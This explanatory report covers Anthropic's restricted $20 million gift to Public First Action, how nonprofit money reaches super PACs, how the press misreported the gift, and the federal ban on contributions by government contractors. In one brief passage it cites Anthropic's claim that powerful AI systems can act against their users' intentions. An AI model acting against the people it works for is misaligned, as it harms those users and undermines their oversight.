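# Anthropic's restriction on its $20 million gift to Public First Action

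## The gift, the restriction and the terms needed to follow them

On 12 February 2026, the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a new nonprofit that campaigns for legal safeguards on AI. Congressional elections were nine months away. Public First Action works with allied super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and most observers assumed the gift was campaign money. The title of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reflects this assumption.

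In the week of 13 April 2026, Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI, published Veronica Irwin's article *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had barred Public First Action from using the gift to influence federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned this restriction before, and Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the contractor ban, the federal law that forbids government contractors from contributing to federal campaigns.

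Irwin's article warned that pro-safeguard candidates, who favour stronger rules for AI developers, might be "even more outgunned than expected". Leading the Future, the main network on the other side, claimed at that point to have raised $125 million and had disclosed $50 million of it. The super PACs allied with Public First Action had disclosed $3.48 million in spending. The gap explains the warning, although it compares money raised on one side with money spent on the other.

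On 21 July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million for Public First Action and said that the nonprofit could use neither gift to influence federal, state or local elections. The restriction the spokesperson had described to Transformer in April covered only federal elections. The difference has some practical importance because Briefly's *Anthropic to donate $20m to US political group backing AI regulation* listed Marsha Blackburn, a Republican running for governor of Tennessee, among the candidates Public First Action was backing.

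### The two camps

Leading the Future came first, launching on 25 August 2025 with $100 million from its backers. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists the backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Brockman gives as a private individual, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. The network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, argue that fast development under light regulation is crucial to the economy and to the race with China. CNN reported that the network's first advertisements dealt with congressional races in Texas and New York.

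In late 2025 two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, announced Public First, a bipartisan group meant to support AI safeguards and, according to a news digest from the Institute for Family Studies, to counter the industry's $100 million. On the day of Anthropic's gift, Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* counted two super PACs in the network, one for each party. Later accounts list three because they include a lead committee that works with both parties and passes money to the other two. That committee is also called Public First, which makes it easy to confuse with Public First Action, the nonprofit that received Anthropic's money.

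| Organisation | Legal form | Leaders | Part in its network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Brad Carson, Chris Stewart | Parent body; received Anthropic's gifts |
| Public First | Super PAC | | Lead committee, both parties |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC | Brad Carson | Democratic races |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC | Chris Stewart | Republican races |
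| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Zac Moffatt, Josh Vlasto | Lead committee; funds the bodies below |
| Think Big, American Mission | Super PACs | | Affiliates that spend on races |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | | Advocacy for an industry-friendly federal framework |

### Why the midterms mattered to both

The two networks disagree most sharply about preemption. When Congress legislates on a subject, it can also stop states from making their own laws on it and void existing ones. By early 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI, but several states had passed laws requiring developers to disclose more about their most powerful models. Those laws would remain in force if Congress did nothing, but a federal law that preempted them would void them even if it required little of developers itself.

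Both camps nominally want a federal law. Leading the Future says it supports candidates who will advance a national regulatory framework. According to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the first gift, Public First Action also supports a federal framework, but opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Its other priorities are transparency from the companies that build frontier models, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The two groups therefore disagree about how strict the federal law should be and whether states should keep their powers until it is enacted.

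Public First Action accuses Leading the Future of calling for a federal standard in public while opposing regulation outright in private. There is some evidence that the industry's position has shifted, but it concerns trade groups, not Leading the Future itself. According to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, TechNet (whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI) and a second group backed by Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for federal transparency legislation in April 2026, after opposing similar bills.

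The industry had already tried to secure preemption without waiting for an election, but it failed to get a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. That December, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI rules. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state's statute, so lasting preemption still needed Congress. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas kept pushing for it there, and Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes AI safety advocates arguing over whether to strike a bargain. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* noted that by June 2026 the White House was reportedly offering to support social media and AI protections for children in exchange for preemption of some state laws.

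Every House seat and about a third of Senate seats were up for election that November. CNBC (2026) described the spending as a bet by AI executives and companies that it would let them influence the AI bills then taking shape in Congress.

Money can also influence politicians before anyone votes. A sitting member who expects a multimillion-dollar campaign against supporters of AI regulation may stay quiet about it, and a credible promise of money from the other side can offset that fear. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, danieleth expected the fight between two large rivals to have a further effect by drawing attention to AI. More people would then vote on the issue, and politicians would have reason to follow voters, who favour regulation, rather than donors. If this forecast is roughly right, what politicians believed about Anthropic's $20 million mattered as well as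 what the money could buy.

### What each kind of organisation may do with a donor's money

Some early confusion about the gift came from mixing up legal forms. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026), for example, calls the recipient a super PAC, but the money went to a nonprofit, which is subject to different rules. The rules are easiest to tell apart by following a sum of money, such as $1,000 from a donor who wants stronger AI laws.

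Suppose she gives it to a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates but may not give money to a candidate or coordinate with a campaign. The super PAC spends her $1,000 on a television advertisement that asks viewers to vote for a particular House candidate. This is an independent expenditure, which means that it openly urges a vote for or against a federal candidate and is made without the campaign's involvement. The super PAC must report both its donors and the expenditure to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects campaign finance reports and enforces federal campaign finance law, so anyone can look up who gave the money and whom it helped. Early in 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC made roughly $1.6 million in independent expenditures supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat.

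Now suppose she gives the $1,000 to a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit named after the paragraph of the US tax code that exempts it. The group doesn't have to name her publicly. It may do some election work, but not as its primary activity, and Transformer reports that people usually interpret this as a limit of just under half the group's spending. The limit applies to the group's total spending, not to each gift. Under that interpretation, a nonprofit that spends $10 million in a year could spend just under $5 million on elections, including all of her $1,000.

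The rest must be spent on other things, such as polling, public events and issue ads. An issue ad is about a policy and may name a politician, but it does not ask for a vote. Much of the argument about Anthropic's gift concerns ads like the one Public First Action ran about Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey. It said that the state needed leaders like him and told viewers to call him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. The ad could easily improve a viewer's opinion of Gottheimer, but because it did not tell viewers how to vote, it did not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules.

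Finally, the donor may make a restricted gift, for example by giving the nonprofit $1,000 on the condition that none of it goes to elections. The nonprofit can still spend her money on a poll or, depending on how she worded the condition, an issue ad, but it cannot use the money to buy a "vote for" ad or give it to a super PAC. The condition covers only her $1,000. If her neighbour gives another $1,000 without a condition, the nonprofit may pass all of it to a super PAC, as long as its total election work stays under the ceiling.

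### How money passes from the nonprofit to the super PACs

Suppose the neighbour gives his $1,000 to the 501(c)(4), which does not publish his name, and the 501(c)(4) gives it to a super PAC. The super PAC has to report where its money came from and how it was spent, so it lists the nonprofit as the donor and reports the advertisement it buys. Every required report has been filed, but the neighbour's name is in none of them. Election spending whose original donor is not publicly named is called dark money.

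Public First Action uses this route. The campaign finance tracker Citation Needed's *Public First* lists six transfers under the nonprofit's name between 17 and 24 February 2026, ranging from $350,000 to $1.5 million and totalling $5.5 million. Another $3 million followed on 16 April. The super PACs can also fund one another. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that in the first quarter of 2026 the Public First super PAC gave its two sister committees just over $1 million, with $740,000 going to the Democratic one and $300,000 to the Republican one. Money transferred this way passes through three organisations before it reaches a television station, and adding up the receipts of all three super PACs counts it twice.

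The February transfers to the super PACs began five days after Anthropic announced its gift. The filings list only the nonprofit, so they cannot rule out that the company's money was passed on, but the restriction is evidence that it was not. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, published the week after Irwin's article, reasoned that if Anthropic's $20 million could not go to elections, at least $5.5 million must have come from other donors, whom Public First Action declined to name. That deduction is sound if the nonprofit kept to the condition, but no published list of donors confirms it.

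Super PACs must report large independent expenditures within a day or two, but many report their donors only once a quarter. When Irwin wrote, the public could therefore see $3.48 million of spending by the three super PACs but only one contribution from Public First Action, $50,000 to Defending Our Values PAC. The first-quarter reports, due on 15 April, showed most of the missing amounts but nothing more about the original donors.

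Leading the Future sends money in the opposite direction. Donors give to the super PAC, which names them, and the super PAC funds the nonprofit Build American AI. Transformer considers it almost certain that Build American AI also has donors it does not name, but the nonprofit is not the network's main means of influencing elections. As Transformer noted, Public First Action's network has been less transparent about its donors than Leading the Future's, even though it campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

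Even careful readers can lose track of these distinctions. In September 2026, Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants tighter campaign finance law, published *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, a long study of the industry's political money. The study names Anthropic among a small group of donors who together gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups in "an open effort to elect candidates". By then, Anthropic had said twice that its gifts to Public First Action could not be spent that way. Citation Needed likewise describes the Public First network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. That may fairly describe the nonprofit's known income, but it does not show that the company paid for the super PACs' advertisements.

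The public record shows a large gift from a named donor with a limit on its use, alongside election money whose original donors are mostly unnamed. Understanding the two together requires knowing exactly what Anthropic forbade, and whether it forbade the same thing in February as it described in July. It also requires knowing why Anthropic restricted the gift. The contractor ban is the obvious candidate, but a company can have other reasons to keep its money out of campaigns. The remaining questions are who paid for the super PACs' work, and whether pro-safeguard candidates fared any worse in 2026 because Anthropic's gift could not fund that work.

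## Public statements and press coverage

Before Anthropic donated, a Washington Examiner reporter asked Brad Carson and a Public First spokesperson to rule out taking the company's money. Neither would, and Anthropic did not respond when asked whether it planned to give. The reporter's article, *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*, was about government contractors paying for election work through nonprofits that keep their donors' names private. Public First's leaders, at least, therefore had reason to think about the legal problem before the gift arrived. Neither they nor Anthropic publicly mentioned the problem when the gift was made.

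### Anthropic's February post

Anthropic devoted most of its 12 February post to arguing for AI regulation. The company wrote that people already use AI to automate cyberattacks and that powerful systems can act against their users' intentions. It also said that new models kept beating a hiring test for engineers, so it had to redesign the test repeatedly. It cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

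Anthropic presented the donation as its response and said the money would go to a new 501(c)(4) that would educate the public about AI, promote safeguards and help keep America ahead in the field. The group would work with people of any party who shared its priorities on transparency, federal law, chip exports and dangerous misuse. A nonprofit can pursue all four through polling, lobbying and issue ads without taking part in an election.

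The passage about politicians is harder to interpret. Anthropic complained that there were few organised efforts to "mobilize people and politicians" who understood the stakes, while "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. It wrote that Public First Action was working to fill that gap. Anyone who followed AI politics would have taken the other side to mean Leading the Future, as Semafor did. Leading the Future is a super PAC that exists mainly to win elections, so it was reasonable to suppose that Public First Action would try to win them for the opposing side.

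The words "election", "candidate" and "super PAC" do not appear in the body of Anthropic's post, and "mobilize" could just as well describe a campaign to get voters to call their senators. Anthropic also did not mention any condition on the money. A reader who knew the tax rules could have worked out from the recipient's legal form that some of the gift might go to elections, but could not have told from the post whether any of it would.

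### How reporters filled the gap

Coverage that day varied considerably in how far it went beyond the post. Axios, the most careful, reported that Anthropic was giving to an advocacy group tied to two super PACs that planned to back candidates, and drew no conclusion about where the company's money would end up. The first sentence of the Bloomberg Government article accurately described a donation to a group that was backing congressional candidates, but the headline wrongly presented the candidates themselves as the beneficiaries of the $20 million.

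Courtney Rozen of Reuters, citing a company statement, wrote that Anthropic would spend $20 million to back candidates who supported regulating AI. The sentence Rozen quoted, about AI companies' responsibility to serve the public good, also appears in the February post, but Anthropic did not commit there to backing candidates. The New York Times likewise reported that Anthropic "said" it was putting the money into a new super PAC operation, in a passage reproduced by Political Wire (2026). The company may have told the Times something it left out of the post, but its later statements make that unlikely.

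Public First Action's own announcements encouraged the mistaken belief that Anthropic's gift paid for its ads. On the day of the gift, the group announced advertising for two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. It would not tell Bloomberg Government how much it was spending on the ads. It had disclosed no money beyond Anthropic's, so most people would connect the gift to the ads.

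But different organisations ran the two campaigns. Defending Our Values PAC, the Republican super PAC in the network, ran the Ricketts ads, which promoted his support for keeping AI chips away from China. Ricketts was running for re-election to the Senate, so the ads supported a federal candidate, and the restriction Anthropic later described would have kept its money from funding them.

Public First Action itself ran the Blackburn ads, which Bloomberg and Axios described differently. Bloomberg presented them as support for Blackburn, who was running for governor. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), published the next day, describes the first ad as supporting two of her bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act, which would write the president's call for a national AI framework into law. If Axios' description is more accurate, a nonprofit could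 plausibly have paid for the ad with money a donor had set aside for public education. Neither outlet reported whose money paid for it.

Reporters were right that Public First Action was trying to affect the midterms, even where they were wrong about Anthropic's gift. The group told Axios that it would send a questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general, asking for their positions on matters such as transparency, child protection and whistleblowers. It wanted AI policy to become a standard campaign topic. Its super PACs were also buying ads, but the public record did not support the claim that Anthropic's money was paying for them.

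Within a week, journalists were treating that step as background. Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) opened by reporting that a PAC "backed by Anthropic PBC" was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores, a Manhattan candidate who favoured safety rules for AI. Four days later, a New York Times headline (2026) also used the words "backed by Anthropic", for an article about ads telling people in northern New Jersey that Congress could leave them exposed to harm from AI. Anthropic's restriction would have prevented its gift from funding the Manhattan ads, because a super PAC paid for them and they supported a candidate for Congress. The gift might have helped pay for the New Jersey ads, which the Times attributed to the nonprofit.

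According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), Anthropic registered a committee called AnthroPAC on 3 April to give money to candidates of both parties. AnthroPAC is funded by employees, who may each contribute up to $5,000 a year, and its money is separate from the $20 million gift. Still, a reader who saw coverage of both could easily have concluded that Anthropic itself was now donating to candidates.

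### Transformer's report in April

Irwin of Transformer asked Anthropic about the contractor ban, which matters because the company had done business with the federal government. A spokesperson replied, "Anthropic restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections." The spokesperson added that the money had gone to a 501(c)(4) and was "exclusively" for that group's work of teaching people about AI policy and promoting safe and responsible AI.

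Carson told the New York Times that Public First Action had raised nearly $50 million. Two months later, Irwin asked whether that figure referred to the nonprofit or to the super PACs. The group's spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, did not answer, give a current total for any of the organisations, or say how much of the money could go to elections. The last omission matters most because the size of the restricted share determines how much the restriction hurt the group.

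Irwin then argued that the two months of misunderstanding had probably helped the group. If people believed that Anthropic backed the super PACs, Public First Action looked like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future, and they could assume from Anthropic's rapid growth that many more millions would follow. The publicity might attract other donors who worried about AI, and politicians might feel safer supporting regulation if they thought someone would defend them at election time. None of this required spending the money on a campaign. Once the restriction was known, Irwin wrote, the group looked "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". Transformer said it was among the outlets that had made the original assumption.

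The argument plausibly describes the incentives, but Irwin named no politician who had changed a position and no donor who had given because of Anthropic. The limited evidence on donors points mildly the other way. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley and the largest individual donor the super PACs had disclosed, told Transformer that the motive for giving was to counteract the AI industry's political spending, and named the OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz PAC in particular. Fundraising also continued after the April report. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gives the group's own total as more than $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the other side's spending. If the group had depended on the misunderstanding, the correction would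 have been more likely to reduce donations. The continued fundraising is weak evidence, though, because many donors may never have heard about the restriction.

"Paper tiger" also looks too strong as a judgment about money. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million, which means that at least $60 million of the June total came from others. In the week of Irwin's article, Carson told Axios that the nonprofit already had more than $50 million in hand. Without Anthropic's gift, it would still have had $30 million. Some of that may have carried its own conditions, and tax rules limit how much the nonprofit can spend on elections, so not all of it could go to campaigns. But it is more than one would expect from the $3.48 million in disclosed super PAC spending. Carson has always conceded that his side has a fraction of Leading the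 Future's money, and argues that it needs less because the public already agrees with it.

Transformer's funding, staff and stated views are relevant to how far to trust its interpretation. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer, whose *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as its main funder. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists several other funders of the centre, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which both support work on AI risks. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, used to run communications at the Center for Effective Altruism, according to Transformer. The publication's stated view is that AI could pose risks to society as a whole.

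All of this puts Transformer much closer to Public First Action's camp than to Leading the Future's. It claims editorial independence from its funders and promises to put criticism to its subjects before publishing. The story embarrassed Public First Action's camp, so a wish to help that camp cannot easily explain it. The central fact doesn't depend on Transformer's reputation, since Anthropic's spokesperson stated it on the record and the company later repeated it under its own name.

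Leading the Future could have drawn a lot of attention to the story. The week it appeared, the network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, gave Axios a statement about their criteria for choosing candidates, and Vlasto later spoke to CNBC about federal regulation. Neither mentioned the restriction in the remarks those outlets published. Perhaps they saw no advantage in telling voters that a rival company was not paying for campaign ads.

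### The correction spreads slowly

Press coverage changed little at first after Transformer's report. On 16 April, in an article about super PACs stockpiling cash, Axios described Anthropic as the nonprofit's only disclosed donor without mentioning that the gift could not reach those super PACs. In late June Fortune (2026) covered the primary in New York's 12th district, where Bores was running, as a battle between a camp "like Anthropic" and a camp "like OpenAI", and concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their millions. This fairly describes which companies favour which policies, but if Public First Action kept to the restriction, it is wrong about who paid, because Anthropic's corporate gift did not fund the race. It is also imprecise about OpenAI, since Brockman's donations are personal.

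Public First Action confirmed the restriction on 9 July. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) attributes to a spokesman for the group the statement that Anthropic's $20 million is for educating the public on AI policy and not for political purposes. This is useful evidence because Public First Action had less to gain from saying so than Anthropic did. Anthropic told Transformer that the gift was restricted just after the reporter had asked whether it was legal, so it had an obvious reason to offer that reassurance. Public First Action benefits from appearing to have plenty of money for campaigns, but its spokesman told a national broadcaster that a quarter of its announced total was unavailable for them.

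A week later, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had made a personal gift in May to the super PAC called Public First, which was free to use it for or against candidates. So by July, three kinds of money were connected to Anthropic: the company's restricted gift, the employees' money in AnthroPAC, and the personal donations that Amodei and some staff had made to the super PACs. Calling a super PAC "Anthropic-backed" is defensible if the phrase refers to those personal donations, but most articles that used it in February were referring to the company's restricted gift.

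Several large outlets reported the restriction together with the donation only when Anthropic announced its second gift. Axios (2026) and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* both included it, and PYMNTS quoted the company's sentence in full. Reuters' coverage changed most clearly. In February, a Reuters reporter had written that Anthropic would spend $20 million to back candidates. The same reporter's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson on the restriction and explains that a nonprofit may run issue ads. It separately lists some of the candidates the affiliated committees had supported, including Ricketts, the Ohio Democrat Brian Poindexter and the Oklahoma Republican Kevin Hern.

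### From "federal elections" to "federal, state, or local office"

Anthropic used its July post mainly to explain why it was giving more. Claude Mythos Preview, one of its models, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and the company now thought transparency rules alone were not enough. It wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and, as a last resort, block the release of dangerous models. It also called Public First Action "nonpartisan", having called it "bipartisan" in February. "Nonpartisan" suggests an organisation that takes no side between the parties rather than one that works with both, which is a more natural description of a group doing public education.

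The post also contained the company's fullest account of the restriction, and it differs from the one that the spokesperson had given in April.

| Date in 2026 | Who described the gift | What the money was for, or could not do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Anthropic, in a post | Public education, safeguards and American leadership in AI; no limit mentioned |
| Week of 13 April | Anthropic's spokesperson, to Transformer | May not influence federal elections; exclusively for the group's educational mission |
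| 9 July | A Public First spokesman, to CNBC | Educating the public on AI policy; not for political purposes |
| 21 July | Anthropic, in a post | Neither gift may influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office |

One explanation is that the restriction never changed and the spokesperson described only part of it in April. Irwin had asked about a federal law on federal campaigns, so the spokesperson would naturally have talked about federal elections. The rest of the answer supports this explanation, because a gift "exclusively" for public education and the promotion of safe AI would not be for electing governors either. The Public First spokesman's description on 9 July, which CNBC published twelve days before Anthropic's post, was also broader than federal elections.

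It is also possible that the restriction originally covered only federal races and that the two organisations widened it later. A donor and a recipient can agree to new terms for unspent money, and negotiations over a second gift would have been a convenient time to apply the same terms to both. Anthropic's July sentence is compatible with this, because "cannot be used" describes the terms in July, which may have differed in February. The difference would matter most for the Blackburn ads in February, because a limit on federal races alone would not have covered a race for governor.

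A more sceptical possibility is that the gift had no binding restriction in February and Anthropic added one, or began to describe an informal understanding as one, after questions about the contractor ban. The public statements don't rule this out. The spokesperson said in the past tense that Anthropic "restricted" its donation but gave no date, and the February post doesn't mention a restriction. But the Washington Examiner had raised the contractor problem before the gift, and a company giving away $20 million would normally take legal advice first. It seems most likely that a broad restriction existed from the start and the spokesperson summarised it narrowly in April, though the evidence for this comes mostly from close reading of the statements' wording.

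The July wording appears narrower than the April wording in one respect. In April the restriction covered influencing federal elections, and in July it covered influencing "the election of any candidate". A campaign that persuaded millions of voters to care about AI before November, without naming any politician, might well influence federal elections, but not obviously the election of a particular candidate. Anthropic wrote in the same post that the donation was meant to raise the "salience" of the policy debate, and it called on candidates as well as policymakers to propose measures against AI's risks. It evidently did not think the restriction prevented Public First Action from making AI an election issue.

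If the restriction is written into the gift agreement, that document would show when the parties signed it, which elections they had in mind, how they defined "influence", and whether they amended anything between February and July. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action appears to have published it. Without it, the public statements are good evidence that both organisations accept that a restriction exists, since both have told reporters so and Anthropic has also said so in writing. The statements are much weaker evidence of the restriction's original terms, and they cannot establish that Public First Action kept the money separate from its election funds in its accounts.

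Because the terms are uncertain, Anthropic's motive is also unclear. A restriction limited to federal elections is roughly what a company would write if its only concern were the contractor ban. If the restriction also covers governors and city councils, it goes further than that federal law would seem to require, which would suggest that Anthropic had some other reason or was being very cautious about the law.

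## The ban on contributions by government contractors

Congress has barred federal contractors from contributing to federal candidates and parties since 1940, as Jacobs, Rohlfing and colleagues (2015) recount in *Federal Appeals Court Upholds Contribution Ban on Government Contractors*. The ban is meant to stop companies from trading donations for contracts and to protect the officials who award them from political pressure. Transformer asked Anthropic about this law in April.

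### What the law forbids

The current text, *Contributions by Government contractors* in the U.S. Code, applies to any person, including a company, who contracts with the United States or one of its agencies. The contract can be of any size and can be for personal services, goods, equipment, land or buildings, as long as money appropriated by Congress pays for at least part of it. The FEC's regulations, *Federal Contractors* in the eCFR, require the contract to be with the federal government itself. A company that sells software to a state is not a federal contractor, even if the state pays with federal money. The Washington Examiner described Anthropic as a major federal contractor because the Defense Department had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

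The ban begins when negotiations for a contract begin, and it lasts until the company finishes the work or the negotiations end, whichever is later. Under the FEC's regulations, the ban begins when the agency sends out a request for proposals, if that happens before negotiations. A company that bids and loses is therefore covered temporarily, and a company with several overlapping contracts may be covered for years without a break.

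During that time the contractor may not "directly or indirectly" make a contribution, or promise one even by implication, to a party, political committee, candidate or "any person for any political purpose or use". A nonprofit counts as a person here, so giving to a 501(c)(4) instead of a super PAC does not automatically make the gift legal.

The FEC applies the phrase "any political purpose or use" only to gifts meant to influence the nomination or election of candidates for federal office, as the League of Women Voters has noted. Taken literally, the phrase could also cover a lobbying campaign or a poll. The FEC's narrower reading fits the general definition of a contribution in campaign finance law, a gift made "for the purpose of influencing any election for Federal office". Whether a contractor's gift to a nonprofit is legal therefore depends largely on what the money is for.

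The FEC's regulations also explicitly exempt state and local elections from the ban. The phrase about influencing federal elections in Anthropic's April statement is close to the legal definition and, like the ban, covers only federal elections. A lawyer writing a condition to satisfy the ban might choose those words, but the spokesperson may have been echoing Transformer's question.

The ban still allows a contractor to pay the running costs of a PAC that its employees fund, which is why Anthropic can have AnthroPAC. A contractor's officers and staff may also give their own money, as Dario Amodei did.

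The law also forbids anyone from knowingly soliciting a prohibited contribution from a contractor, so Public First Action had its own reason to want a clear condition on the gift.

### Why the ban survived Citizens United

In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations may spend unlimited amounts on independent expenditures. An appeals court then ruled that individuals may give unlimited amounts to groups that make only such expenditures. The two decisions led to super PACs, but neither struck down the ban on contributions by government contractors.

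The comedian Stephen Colbert asked the FEC whether he could set up a super PAC and cover it on his television show. The FEC replied in *Advisory Opinion 2011-11* (2011) that the committee could take unlimited money from individuals, unions and corporations, but none from federal contractors, foreign nationals, national banks or corporations organised under an act of Congress. The agency's guide *Federal government contractors* (2024) repeats the ban on contractor contributions to super PACs and adds that contractors may not pay for independent expenditures themselves.

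The main court decision is *Wagner v. FEC*. Three people with federal contracts argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech and treated them unequally. The full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in July 2015, almost four years after they sued. By then two of the three had finished their contracts and could donate again, so only Jan Miller's claim was left. The judges unanimously rejected it.

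According to the FEC's summary, the court asked whether the ban served a sufficiently important interest and was "closely drawn" to avoid restricting political association unnecessarily. This test is demanding, but easier for the government to pass than the strict scrutiny the plaintiffs wanted. The court found a long record of federal and state scandals in which money had bought contracts, and thought more would follow if the ban were struck down. It also noted that contractors could still take part in politics in other ways and could contribute again once their contracts ended.

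The D.C. Circuit's *Judgment* (2015) upholds the ban only for "contributions by an individual contractor to a federal candidate or political party". The law firm Pillsbury points out that the court did not address corporate contractors, independent expenditures or gifts to super PACs. Jacobs and colleagues say it is also an open question whether the ban can constitutionally cover contributions to PACs that advocacy groups set up.

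Companies can argue that if independent spending does not corrupt politicians, as the Supreme Court reasoned in *Citizens United*, then a contractor's gift to a super PAC shouldn't either. The government can reply that contracting is different because officials can see which bidders have funded the super PACs that support their party, so a super PAC's independence from the candidate does little to reassure a rival bidder. No court has settled the question. To rely on the argument, a company would have to sue first, as the *Wagner* plaintiffs did, or make the gift and be ready to defend it. Neither option would have been much use to a donor hoping to affect elections nine months away.

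### What violations have cost

The FEC went years without fining any contractor for a contribution to a super PAC. According to Norton and Jacobs (2017), in *Federal Government Contractor Fined for Super PAC Contribution*, the first contractor it fined was Suffolk Construction, a Boston company with an Army Corps of Engineers contract at West Point. Suffolk made two $100,000 contributions in 2015 to Priorities USA Action, which supported Hillary Clinton. The super PAC returned the money after a press report revealed Suffolk's federal work. Suffolk agreed to pay $34,000 in a settlement with the FEC (*Conciliation Agreement*, 2017). The agency did not find that Suffolk had broken the law knowingly and willfully.

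Hamilton Company, which makes laboratory equipment, gave $300,000 to Americans for Prosperity Action in November 2020. Hamilton argued that it was not a contractor because it had only filled purchase orders and had never won a contract by answering a request for proposals. The FEC replied that Hamilton had a long-term Defense Department contract to maintain robotics, which was enough to make it a contractor. Under the FEC's *Conciliation Agreement* (2022), the company paid $56,000, although it had already obtained a refund.

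Marathon Petroleum had an even better excuse. Wiley Rein's *FEC Punishes Major Oil Company For Super PAC Contributions* (2022) says the company's lawyers approved $1.5 million in gifts to two super PACs without knowing that its Detroit office was bidding to sell jet fuel to the government. The contract was worth $1 million, a trivial amount for Marathon. Marathon also raised the constitutional argument about super PACs. The commissioners still voted 6–0 for a settlement that required it to pay $85,000.

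Owens, Jacobs and Norton (2021) report in *Federal Contractor Pays Record Fine For Illegal Contribution* that a Florida disaster response firm paid what was then a record fine. The FEC's *Conciliation Agreement* with MEI Services concerned a smaller gift.

| Contractor | Prohibited gifts | Fine | Fine as a share of the gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffolk Construction | $200,000 | $34,000 | 17% |
| Florida disaster response firm | $525,000 | $125,000 | 24% |
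| Hamilton Company | $300,000 | $56,000 | 19% |
| Marathon Petroleum | $1,500,000 | $85,000 | 6% |
| MEI Services | $139,500 | $22,000 | 16% |

At these rates, the fine on a $20 million gift would be between about $1.1 million and $4.8 million. This estimate is rough, because these gifts were all far smaller and several of the companies had made honest mistakes. Still, the fine alone would probably not have deterred a company as rich as Anthropic. The publicity and the effect on its standing with government customers could easily have mattered more.

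The FEC has been much more lenient when the gift comes from a different company in the contractor's corporate family. In October 2012 Chevron Corporation gave $2.5 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, while its subsidiary Chevron U.S.A. held federal contracts. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2014) required that the subsidiary be a separate and distinct legal entity and that the parent have enough revenue from other sources to pay for the gift. Chevron met both requirements. The two companies had separate management and mostly different directors, though they shared an address and possibly a chief executive. The FEC's *Certification* (2014) records a 5–1 vote to find no reason to believe that either company had broken the law.

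Robert Weissman of the watchdog Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that this distinction "essentially guts the law", since any business can split into one company that donates and another that takes contracts. The article, *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year* (2025), names several contractors whose gifts that year may have broken the ban, including some that relied on the same distinction.

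Lawyers who advise contractors describe stricter enforcement. In *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Llewelyn Engel says that regulators and courts "continue to enforce the ban strictly" and warns against using super PACs to get around it. The cases support Engel's view when contractors give to super PACs in their own names, but Weissman's when the gifts are less direct. For gifts in a contractor's own name, the FEC has fined even a company that didn't know it was bidding.

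### Four ways to give $20 million

For a contractor that wanted to give $20 million to the AI safeguards movement in February 2026, giving it to a super PAC would have been the simplest option and the most clearly illegal. The super PAC would have had to name the company in its next report. A watchdog could then have looked the company up in the government's public database of contracts, as the Campaign Legal Center did with Hamilton. The company would have had little defence beyond the untested constitutional argument.

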